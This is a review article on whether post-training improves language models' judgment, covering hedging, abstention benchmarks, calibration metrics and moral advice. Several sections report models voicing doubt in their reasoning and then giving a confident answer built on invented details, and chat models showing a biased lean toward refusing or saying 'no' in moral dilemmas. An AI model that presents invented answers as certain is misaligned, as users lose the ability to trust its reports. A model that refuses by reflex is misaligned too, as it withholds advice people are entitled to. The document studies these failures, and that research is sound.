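# Evidence that post-training improves language models' judgment: hedging, unanswerable questions and moral reasoning

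## What post-training changes and how better judgment would differ from better style

Post-training turns a language model that has learned to predict text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers mostly look at how helpful and accurate the assistant becomes. Researchers have separately studied whether post-training also improves judgment, meaning whether the assistant expresses doubt in the right places, recognizes when a question has no answer, and reasons about moral problems better than the text predictor did. Some studies report gains, while others report no change or a loss. The gains are hard to interpret because a model can learn to sound careful without getting better at judging when to be careful.

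### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the real document. A base model therefore continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow an exam question with an answer or with another exam question.

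*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one complete process for turning a base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data and the intermediate versions from each stage, so outside researchers can test the same model before and after every step. For the 32-billion-parameter version, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9.

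Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer assembles prompts with example responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses through the same next-token training as before. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which describes a similar recipe, says the aim is to teach the model to follow instructions and format its responses well. The examples can come from other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the training examples for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, included about 2.3 million reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The new model could also imitate those models' habits of caution, good or bad.

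Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model to predict those choices, then trains the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 200,000 such pairs. A comparison records which response was chosen but not why, so a rater's dislike of hedges influences the training along with the rater's knowledge.

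Training with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program. For example, the program checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, and reinforcement learning makes responses that pass more likely. The effect on caution depends on the reward for abstaining, which means declining to give a definite answer because the question or the available knowledge does not support one. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, so "I don't know" received the same penalty as a mistake. TruthRL, an existing method they compared with their own, gives abstentions a reward of 0.

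Real pipelines depart from this order. The Olmo team also made a version called RL-Zero by applying verifiable rewards directly to the base model. The base model's late training data already included instructions and reasoning traces, which the team added to prepare it for later training. Comparing the base and final versions may therefore understate the overall effect of assistant-style data.

### Three behaviors that call for judgment

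A hedge is wording that signals less than full confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, imagine a model that describes Barack Obama as an American politician and adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." The hedge fits if the model, asked for the birth year twenty more times, sometimes gives 1962 or 1955. It does not fit if 1961 comes back every time. Their score for a response is

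faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its assertions,

where decisiveness is how likely a reader would think the assertion from the wording alone, and confidence is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it. The score penalizes needless hedges and missing ones alike. It compares the wording with the model's own consistency, though, and not with the truth: a model that always gives the same wrong year, flatly, scores perfectly.

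The second behavior is recognizing when a question can't be answered as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of this skill, uses a question from a dog owner who writes that the vet prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone and asks how much to give. The owner has left out the dog's weight, and the answer would be 50 mg for a 10-kilogram dog but 150 mg for a 30-kilogram dog. The benchmark counts a wide range of replies as abstention, including "I don't know", a caveat, a request for the missing detail, and a partial answer.

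Suppose a school-bus driver tells a friend in confidence that he has had two seizures this year and has hidden them from his employer, and the friend must decide what to do. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) breaks moral reasoning into identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action consistent with the weighing. In this case, the friend has to weigh the promise of silence and the driver's livelihood against the children's safety, and it matters whether the driver would stop driving if the friend asked him to. Although there is no answer key, we can still check whether the recommendation changes when the man works at a desk instead, as it should, and stays the same when only his name is different.

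### Three explanations of a higher score

A model that does better on such cases after post-training may have learned to separate cases it could not separate before, such as dosage questions with and without the dog's weight. It may instead make better use of a distinction that the base model already drew in its internal states but did not use in its answers. Or it may have changed only in style, picking up careful phrases that it applies regardless of the truth or the moral facts of the case. Such a model would warn the dog's owner that doses vary even if she had stated the weight.

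Moral philosophers have a similar worry about style. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A test that measures only outputs is subject to what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

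*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides the clearest case of post-training improving how models use information they already have. Laubrock compared six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions. He trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell true statements from false ones, including some that contained a negation. The probes had perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model. But several base models answered poorly when asked whether a statement was true, and post-training corrected their answers.

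This is a real improvement for users, who see the model's answers but not its activations. But the model already represented the information before post-training, so this is not a new ability. A probe or a better prompt might have recovered the same information without retraining, and further training of the same sort will stop helping once the answers reflect everything the model represents. Post-training can also make the answers reflect that information less well. When the same models judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI, probes again separated the classes well, but post-training made the answers worse.

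However, the line between gaining a new ability and making better use of an existing one is blurry. A probe learns from labeled examples, and a more powerful classifier will find more information in the same activations. In the authorship task, even a count of short word sequences did well, so the information was already present in the raw text. Whether a model "already represented" something is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how easily a simple classifier can extract it.

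### Measuring confidence and abstention

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of the answers a model gives at 70% confidence, 70% should be right; in general, P(right | confidence = p) = p. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size:

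ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right in group − mean confidence in group|.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

AUROC = P(a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one), with ties counting half.

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, points out that a model can be well calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong answers. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. One measure can also change while the other barely does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, followed four open training recipes from supervised fine-tuning to preference training. Overconfidence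 on multiple-choice questions rose by 9 percentage points on average, while AUROC, after a standard rescaling of the confidences, changed by less than 0.02 in every recipe.

For abstention, two rates carry the information. The correct abstention rate H is the number of abstentions on unanswerable questions divided by the number of unanswerable questions (AbstentionBench reports it as recall). The false abstention rate F is the number of abstentions on answerable questions divided by the number of answerable questions. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, turns the pair into a sensitivity and a criterion:

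d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of question. It is zero when the model abstains equally often on both. The criterion, c, measures how much doubt the model needs before it abstains, and a positive value means the model is reluctant to abstain. The same formulas apply to hedging, with hedged wrong answers in place of correct abstentions and hedged right answers in place of false abstentions.

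Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that models with similar scores can make opposite errors. On a benchmark that tests decisions about whether to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. The Gemma model rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the Phi model called it on most examples, whether or not it was needed. They told the cases apart about equally well, but the Gemma model needed to call the tool more often and the Phi model less often.

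### Why more abstention settles nothing

Suppose half the questions on a test are unanswerable, and a model abstains on 30% of all the questions before training and 50% after. Very different changes in the model could produce that increase.

| | Correct abstentions | False abstentions | All abstentions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 30% | 1.3 | +0.6 |
| After: answers separate the questions better | 90% | 10% | 50% | 2.6 | 0 |
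| After: same separation, less doubt needed | 74% | 26% | 50% | 1.3 | 0 |
| After: extra abstentions scattered at random | 64% | 36% | 50% | 0.7 | 0 |

Correct abstentions rise in all three cases, so a benchmark that measured only those would show progress for all three trained models. Better separation could come from a new ability or from better use of a distinction the model could already make, and d′ can't be used to tell which. Lowering the criterion alone also counts as better use if the model was too reluctant to abstain before training. Here, it makes the model abstain on 24 more of every hundred unanswerable questions, but also on 16 more of every hundred answerable ones. A change in style alone would produce scattered abstentions, which cut d′ nearly in half.

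Error rates have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues note that withholding answers at random lowers the share of questions a model gets wrong. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, but the second might be just as reliable if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Their remedy is to compare models when they answer the same share of questions (the same coverage).

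When models trained with TruthRL abstained, the answers they withheld would have been wrong 84.3% of the time, averaged over nine combinations of model and test. Zhang and colleagues then took the models as they were before that training, sampled their answers repeatedly, and withheld those whose meaning varied most. Of these, 84.6% would have been wrong. The signal for when to abstain therefore existed before the training, and TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

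In the clearest example, Moon told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if their probability of being right exceeded a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. When Moon told the same models never to abstain, they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so the extra abstentions had withheld many correct answers.

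### Four tests

The explanations make different predictions once researchers look beyond the headline rate.

| Test | New ability | Better use of an old distinction | Style only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution items (different in kind from the training data) | d′ stays higher as far as the ability reaches | d′ stays higher, or a better criterion persists, where the base model already drew the distinction | Careful phrases may carry over, but d′ does not rise |
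| False abstentions | Flat or falling while correct ones rise | Flat or falling if answers separate cases better; rising if only the criterion moved | Rising at least as fast as correct ones |
| Reworded items | Same decision while the meaning is the same | Same decision while the meaning is the same | Decision follows the wording |
| Action against talk | The model withholds the dose and asks for the weight | The model withholds the dose and asks for the weight | The model voices doubt and names a dose anyway |

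These tests are good at detecting when an apparent improvement is only a change in style, but they are much less useful for distinguishing a new ability from better use of one the base model already had. That distinction requires evidence about the base model, either from probes or from prompts that contain worked examples.

To show better judgment on out-of-distribution items, a model has to be better at telling cases apart. Dong and colleagues trained models on questions about whether a tool suits a situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Training that only made the models readier to act also shifted their criterion on six other benchmarks, in all 23 pairings of model and benchmark scored. Training on the correct answers raised both sensitivity (d′) and accuracy on unseen questions of the same type, with accuracy rising by 17 to 24 percentage points. On the other benchmarks,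 however, d′ rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled answers did as well. So a change in how often a model abstains can spread widely while a real gain in telling cases apart stays limited to the type of question used in training. A gain that doesn't carry over to unfamiliar items may therefore be a narrow ability rather than a change in style. Such an ability can also make answers worse elsewhere. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled authorship judgments of news texts to a model's training data, the model improved on newspaper and textbook passages but got chat messages backwards.

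A model that abstains on an answerable question may still have good reason to be unsure. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models true-or-false logic problems, then added "Unknown" as an option. All the problems had an answer, but the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 20 points. Without the option, they got about 66% of those same problems right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer and were only imitating abstention. The 66% figure only partly supports this, because a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. Much of the doubt may therefore have been warranted.

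They also replaced "Unknown" with random words such as "Triangular", and the models chose those nearly as often. One model's output described the odd word as a placeholder for uncertainty. That is a reasonable interpretation of why a third option would be there, so the choice may reflect judgment even though it looks like style.

Some of the clearest failures appeared when researchers reworded the prompt. Moon fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B to abstain according to a stated threshold, and at a threshold of 75% the trained model answered 1% of questions. When he added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered at least 93%. Dong and colleagues reversed their questions, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" now meant "act". In four of 16 models, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No". The other 12 stayed reluctant under both wordings, as expected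 if their criterion depended on the content. The equivalent test for moral cases changes how the facts are presented but not the facts themselves. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, placed the morally relevant features of new scenarios among irrelevant details, and several models then did significantly worse than people at identifying them.

Comparing what a model says with what it does shows whether its expressed doubt affects its behavior. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length often voiced uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer, sometimes after inventing the missing detail. A grader who read only the reasoning would have credited those models with judgment that their final answers didn't show. A model can also abstain when it is confident enough to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models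 use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o was instructed to answer only above a given confidence threshold. At 80% confidence, it still abstained half the time when the threshold was only about 46%.

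## Released models compared before and after post-training

Comparisons between released versions of a model cover systems that people use, with post-training at its usual scale. They can show that answers changed between two versions, but they rarely show which part of the training caused the change, because one stage of training mixes many kinds of data.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues, working at Meta, built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets: 17 that already existed, and three that they made by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems. It contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones on which a model should not abstain. The questions fall into six scenarios:

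- Answer unknown: which country will host the 2050 Olympics.
- False premise: when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*.
- Stale: the current audience score of a television series, which may have changed since the model's training.
- Subjective: who the most innovative inventor of our time is.
- Underspecified context: which of two students wants to study science, when the text mentions only that a counselor advised them both.
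- Underspecified intent: when "we" last missed a basketball tournament, from a user who hasn't named a team.

The language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified each response as an abstention or not. It agreed with the researchers' labels 88% of the time and identified 83% of the abstentions. Its input also indicated whether the tested model should abstain, which may have affected its borderline decisions. The hand-labeled responses came only from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so the 88% may not hold for base models, whose output can continue into new questions.

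### The Tülu 3 checkpoints, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI made its Tülu 3 models by putting Meta's Llama 3.1 base models through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and released the model after each stage. Kirichenko and colleagues tested every stage at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own post-trained version of the same base models. The table gives their averages across datasets. Recall is the correct abstention rate, and accuracy is how often answers to answerable questions were right.

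| Version | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Tülu 3 after verifiable rewards | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 66% | 70% | 64% | 74% |

Full Tülu post-training raised recall by 7 percentage points in the small model and 17 in the large one. Accuracy rose more, by 33 and 29 points respectively.

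Supervised fine-tuning left the small model's average abstention recall flat. Recall rose in most scenarios but dropped sharply on questions with underspecified context, like the dog owner's. These questions make up 12 of the benchmark's 30 question sets, counting subsets separately, so the drop offset the gains elsewhere. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the Tülu training data contained few prompts of this kind.

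DPO then added 10 points at both sizes. The last stage, training with verifiable rewards, lowered the small model's score by 2 points and the large one's by 1. Both losses are small, and this stage barely changed accuracy either, so the losses alone are weak evidence that verifiable rewards damage abstention.

Recall alone can't show whether the gains come from a lower criterion. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that fell on unanswerable questions. If d′ stays the same, lowering the criterion raises recall but reduces precision. Suppose half the questions are unanswerable, and a model abstains on 50% of those with 90% precision. If recall rises to 70% only because the criterion moved, precision falls to about 83%. If precision stays at 90%, d′ must have risen from about 1.6 to 1.9.

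They found that Tülu post-training lowered precision on stale questions at both model sizes. Part of the gain on those questions therefore probably came from the models abstaining more readily. They learned to warn that their information might be out of date, and gave the warning even on questions whose answers hadn't changed. The paper describes no similar loss in the other scenarios, and across the benchmark most models had precision close to 1 on most datasets. This is evidence that the models got better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. But precision depends on the mix of questions. In a dataset where nearly every question is unanswerable, even a model that abstains on everything has precision near 1, so the false abstention rate would be more informative.

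Tülu's gains may not extend to types of question absent from its training data. That data included examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline or question, and AbstentionBench takes several of its question sets from CoCoNot too. Those sets appear in every scenario except underspecified context, the one where recall fell. AbstentionBench is therefore only partly an out-of-distribution test for Tülu. The pattern is what we would expect if the models had learned to abstain on the types of question they saw in training and to answer everything else.

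### Reasoning models

Models trained further to reason at length before answering had much larger losses. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the instruct models they started from. Average recall fell from 66% in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to 46% in DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, and from 71% in Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct to 43% in s1.1 32B. The paper's abstract reports the average drop as 24%, meaning 24 percentage points, which is about a third of the original models' correct abstentions. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, which the reasoning training had concentrated on.

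In one example, the question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 meters above the ground, but omits the ladder's length and every other speed. s1.1 wrote several times in its reasoning that the length was missing. It tried lengths of 5, 3√2 and 6 meters, wrote that it was going in circles, and gave option B as its final answer. When the judge could read the reasoning as well as the answer, it counted more abstentions, but precision fell because the reasoning also contained doubts about answerable questions. Doubt in the reasoning is therefore an informative but unreliable sign that a question is unanswerable, and neither model made good use of it.

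When s1.1's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved on four mathematics and science datasets, while its recall stayed flat or got worse. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear trend when the researchers changed its reasoning effort. Its average recall of 66% was close to GPT-4o's 69%, so long reasoning evidently doesn't have to lower recall by 20 points or more.

It is less clear what caused the drop. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training with verifiable rewards for clear-cut correct answers biases models toward definite answers. However, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama never received those rewards itself, because it learned by imitating the output of a larger reasoning model. The test procedure may also have contributed, since the researchers ended the reasoning by inserting a phrase announcing a final answer, which could have pushed the model to commit to one.

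A system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question, recovered some of the loss without any training. Kirichenko and colleagues' prompt told models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified or rested on a mistake. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. An instruction adds nothing to what a model can detect about a question, so the extra correct abstentions must have drawn on distinctions the model could already make. This is partly evidence against the researchers' own doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty.

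### Newer models and DeclineCraft

AbstentionBench covers models from 2024 and early 2025. In *DECLINECRAFT* (October 2026), Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro tested 27 models, both newer and older, on questions about the video game Minecraft. They chose the game because its makers keep adding to it and a public wiki records the date of each addition, so a model can't have learned the answer to a question about something added after its training cutoff.

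The researchers took a copy of the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025 and generated 700 questions that it answers, plus 300 unanswerable ones about features that appear only on pages created later. Every question opens with a short scene from a player's point of view. In one, the player is jumping a horse over a fence and asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The old wiki pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor but not copper. A second model screened the questions, and the researchers read all the unanswerable ones and replaced 21 that were malformed.

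To check whether models had seen the later pages in training, Thakur and colleagues had them answer the 300 questions from memory. GPT-OSS 120B did best, at 19.8%. Its published knowledge cutoff is June 2024, before any of the later pages existed, so its right answers were probably good guesses based on older game rules. The researchers found no sign of leakage in any model.

The criterion for a correct abstention is strict. For the copper armor question, Gemma 4 31B replied that the pages it had didn't contain the answer and that it would need to know whether such armor exists, which counts as an abstention. Qwen3 32B stated that copper horse armor is not a recognized item in the game and would therefore give 0 points (the correct answer is 4). This is a premise denial and doesn't count, because a model whose information stops in 2025 can't rule out later additions to the game. A judge model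 sorted the responses into abstentions, denials and attempted answers, and its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70. The humans often disagreed with one another, mostly over responses that professed ignorance and then denied the premise.

The largest effect came from the information in the prompt. Without any wiki pages, models correctly abstained on an average of 17% of the unanswerable questions. With five retrieved passages from the old wiki, they correctly abstained on 56%, even though the passages didn't contain the answers, and false abstentions fell from 9% to 3%. The passages made the models much better at telling answerable from unanswerable questions, with no change to their weights. When Thakur and colleagues let the models ask for up to two more rounds of passages, correct abstention fell to 46%, while accuracy on the answerable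 questions rose by less than a point.

Newer models were no better at abstaining correctly. Across the 27 models, the rank correlation between release month and correct abstention was −0.16 (p = 0.42), where 1 would mean that every newer model did better than every older one. With so few models, the data fit a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.2, which allows for a moderate decline but not a strong improvement. Larger models answered more accurately, but the number of parameters had no significant association with correct abstention. None of the 27 is a base model, so these figures only compare post-trained models with each other. They show that progress in base training and post-training together did not reliably make newer models more willing to admit that they lacked an answer.

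Users can switch extended reasoning, or "thinking", on and off in thirteen of the models. The weights are the same in both settings, so this comparison avoids the differences in training that complicate AbstentionBench's pairs. Without retrieved passages, switching thinking on lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average. The fall was statistically significant for eight models, and no model improved significantly. Thakur and colleagues tracked individual questions and found that a little over half of the lost abstentions became premise denials and the rest became attempted answers. With passages in the prompt, the average change was only −0.9 points, but the six Qwen3 models gained 11.6 points on average and the other seven models lost 11.6.

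The findings about release date and thinking both depend on the strict scoring. When the researchers counted premise denials as correct abstentions, newer models did better (a correlation of +0.47, p = 0.01). Thinking without retrieval no longer hurt on average (+1.9 points, with five significant increases and three significant decreases). The benefit of retrieval held under either rule. So newer models, and models with thinking switched on, decline to answer about as often as others or more often, but they tend to do it by asserting that the thing they were asked about doesn't exist.

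Whether that is worse judgment depends on what the model could reasonably infer. The strict rule makes sense when a user asks about something new and is told it isn't real. But a denial shows some recognition that the question is odd, unlike an invented armor value. The prompt never mentioned that the game might have changed since the model's training, and Thakur and colleagues didn't test whether saying so would lead the model to admit ignorance instead of denying. If it did, the problem would be a bad default assumption about dates, which is easier to correct than a failure to notice missing knowledge.

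Scoring is unlikely to explain the drop in AbstentionBench, though. Its judge had instructions to count a reply that points out a problem with the question as an abstention, so it would probably have accepted many premise denials, yet the two reasoning models still lost 24 points. AbstentionBench compares models before and after reasoning training, while DeclineCraft compares one trained model with and without its reasoning. If training had damaged the model's abstention in both modes, DeclineCraft's comparison would not reveal it.

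Three models that other researchers had fine-tuned specifically to abstain did so on nearly 90% of DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions, but they also abstained on many more of the answerable ones.

### Questions with no right option

A multiple-choice question with only wrong options puts more pressure on a model to answer, because the format calls for a choice. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models sums such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4, and general-knowledge and medical questions with the right answer removed. They gave credit for pointing out that no option was right or for supplying the right answer anyway. One version of the prompt warned that the answer might not be listed, the standard version gave no warning, and the hardest told the model to choose one of the options regardless.

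On the sums, post-training nearly eliminated this behavior in some models. The table shows results for the standard condition and for an ordinary version of the test in which one of the two options was right.

| Model | Version | Credit when no option is right | Accuracy when one option is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 41% | 100% |
| | Post-trained | 0% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 80% | 100% |
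| | Post-trained | 39% | 95% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | Base | 99% | 100% |
| | Post-trained | 16% | 89% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Base | 92% | 100% |
| | After instruction tuning | 12% | 86% |
| | After preference training | 100% | 100% |

The post-trained models chose the right option at least 86% of the time when there was one, so inability to do the addition explains little of the loss. DeepSeekMath is the most informative row because it shows the stages separately. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions removed most of the behavior, and the next stage restored all of it. Post-training therefore doesn't have to cause the loss, and a later stage can undo the effect of an earlier one. The loss also varies by subject, and the post-trained Qwen2.5-14B did better than its base model on general-knowledge questions.

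But there are good reasons to doubt that the base models had better judgment. The prompt told the model to respond only with A or B. Instruction tuning trains models to follow such requests, and base models often don't follow them. Góral and colleagues also gave credit for the right answer even when it wasn't an option, so a base model that continued "0 + 0" with "0" got full marks without detecting any problem with the question. In the hardest condition, the prompt explicitly told the model to choose an option, and the model could earn credit only by not doing so.

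Follow-up tests by Góral and colleagues support this interpretation. Llama 3.1 405B, a post-trained model, averaged 80% across six differently worded instructions, compared with 43% with the original wording alone. The Qwen2-Math base model fell from 98% to 82%. Scores rose when the researchers dropped the instruction about the format, and rose a great deal when they let models reason step by step before answering. Models that picked a wrong option had therefore often kept the ability to recognize that it was wrong, and post-training had changed how much weight they gave to instructions over that knowledge. For a user whose question contains a mistake, this is just as bad as if they had lost that ability, but better instructions can fix the problem. People in a parallel test showed a similar tendency to go along with the instructions.

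The best-known early evidence that post-training can harm a model's calibration also came from multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question. Confidence was the probability that the model assigned to each option. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model, which is almost perfect, and 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI didn't report whether the post-trained model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. In Moon's results for smaller open models, overconfidence grew but AUROC hardly changed. This suggests that much of such damage may be to the scale of the confidences and not to their order. If so, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would repair most of it.

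### Moral judgment in chat models

AbstentionBench includes ambiguous moral dilemmas among its subjective questions and rewards a model for not taking sides. That standard is reasonable for survey questions but less suitable for advice. The school-bus driver's friend has to choose what to do, and choosing to keep quiet would also affect the children on the bus.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied this kind of advice in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They gave 22 dilemmas to chat models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When a dilemma set the benefits of an action against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better result.

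In a second experiment, with 474 people, most of the models showed a bias toward answering "no", which is harder to defend. Their advice flipped when the question asked about refraining from an action instead of taking it. A model with this bias would tell the friend not to report the driver, and would also tell him not to keep the secret. The people did not show this bias. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas that the researchers adapted from Reddit posts.

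An omission bias could reflect the common moral view that causing harm is worse than allowing it, but the bias toward "no" can't reflect a moral view, because the situation is the same under both wordings. A model biased toward "no" clearly fails the rewording test. Its bias resembles the preference for the word "No" that Dong and colleagues found in four of their 16 models.

Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning for use as chatbots, and concluded that the biases probably come from the fine-tuning. This is the closest thing to before-and-after evidence on moral judgment in released models, and it is evidence that fine-tuning made judgment worse. It is less direct than the Tülu comparison because it doesn't separate the stages of post-training. A base model without the biases doesn't necessarily judge well, since a model that answered at random would also show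 no lean toward "no". But the comparison suggests that chatbot training can add a habit of cautious refusal regardless of what the user is asking about.

### Why model families can't isolate post-training

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had models play a range of characters and fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey of which moral concerns a person finds important. They called a model robust if its answers stayed stable when it repeated the survey as the same character. Model family explained about 96% of the variance in robustness, and model size had no systematic effect. The Claude models were much more robust than the rest.

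The variance explained by model family can't be divided between the stages of training without models that share one stage and differ in another. Post-training may be responsible, since developers tend to reuse a post-training recipe across a family, and size, which mostly reflects base training, made little difference. But models in a family usually share much of their base training data and design as well, and a developer who changes one of these between generations often changes the others. Robustness in this sense also measures consistency rather than quality, since a model that gave every character the same thoughtless answers would score very well.

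AbstentionBench includes a comparison in which only the post-training differs, because Meta and the Allen Institute each post-trained the same Llama 3.1 base models. At 8 billion parameters, Meta's version reached 66% recall on unanswerable questions and the Allen Institute's final Tülu model reached 51%, a 15-point difference due to the post-training recipe alone. At 70 billion parameters, Tülu was 2 points ahead.

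## What human raters, reward models and test scores reward

The gap in abstention between Meta's and the Allen Institute's 8-billion-parameter models shows that something in post-training pushes models toward caution or away from it. For factual questions, most measurements contradict the style explanation, which assumes that raters like answers that sound judicious and that preference training teaches models to sound that way. Raters and reward models have tended to rate hedged answers lower, and most tests give an honest "I don't know" the same score as a mistake. Moral advice may be different, because raters have no answer key and must rely more on how thoughtful the advice sounds.

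### Raters and hedged answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) investigated why the models of 2023 used overconfident wording. They first tested a public reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on preference data, giving it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses in 30 common phrasings. The reward model penalized any remark about certainty, and penalized doubt most. Plain statements averaged 4.03, confident wording such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged wording such as "Perhaps it's" averaged −1.86. These scores have no unit, so only their order and spacing are meaningful. The drop from plain to confident wording (3.2) was larger than the drop from confident to hedged wording (2.7).

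Zhou and colleagues then searched the preference datasets behind the reward model for the same kinds of wording. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the responses that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Confident phrases appeared in 2.72% of chosen responses and 2.95% of rejected ones, so raters didn't favor those either. Raters did show a bias against hedging in direct comparisons, where hedged text won 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than confident text.

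Those differences are small, and raters' dislike of hedging may not have caused them. The two responses in a pair differ in content as well as wording, and a model may hedge more when it doesn't know the answer. Raters who cared only about accuracy would then also reject hedged responses more often. Whatever the raters' motive, a reward model that learns to associate hedges with bad answers will penalize a hedge on a good answer too.

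The models changed in the direction these scores predict. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning produced more hedges than confident phrases when asked to signal certainty, while the version after RLHF did the opposite. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, but the chat versions had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

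A model's hedges can help people judge whether its answers are right. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine released models to signal how certain they were, 53% of the confidently worded answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. In a trivia game about little-known capitals, players decided whether to rely on an AI agent's answer or look it up. When the agent hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group, which received no feedback, relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on confident ones. So when training removes a hedge, readers take the plain statement that remains as certain.

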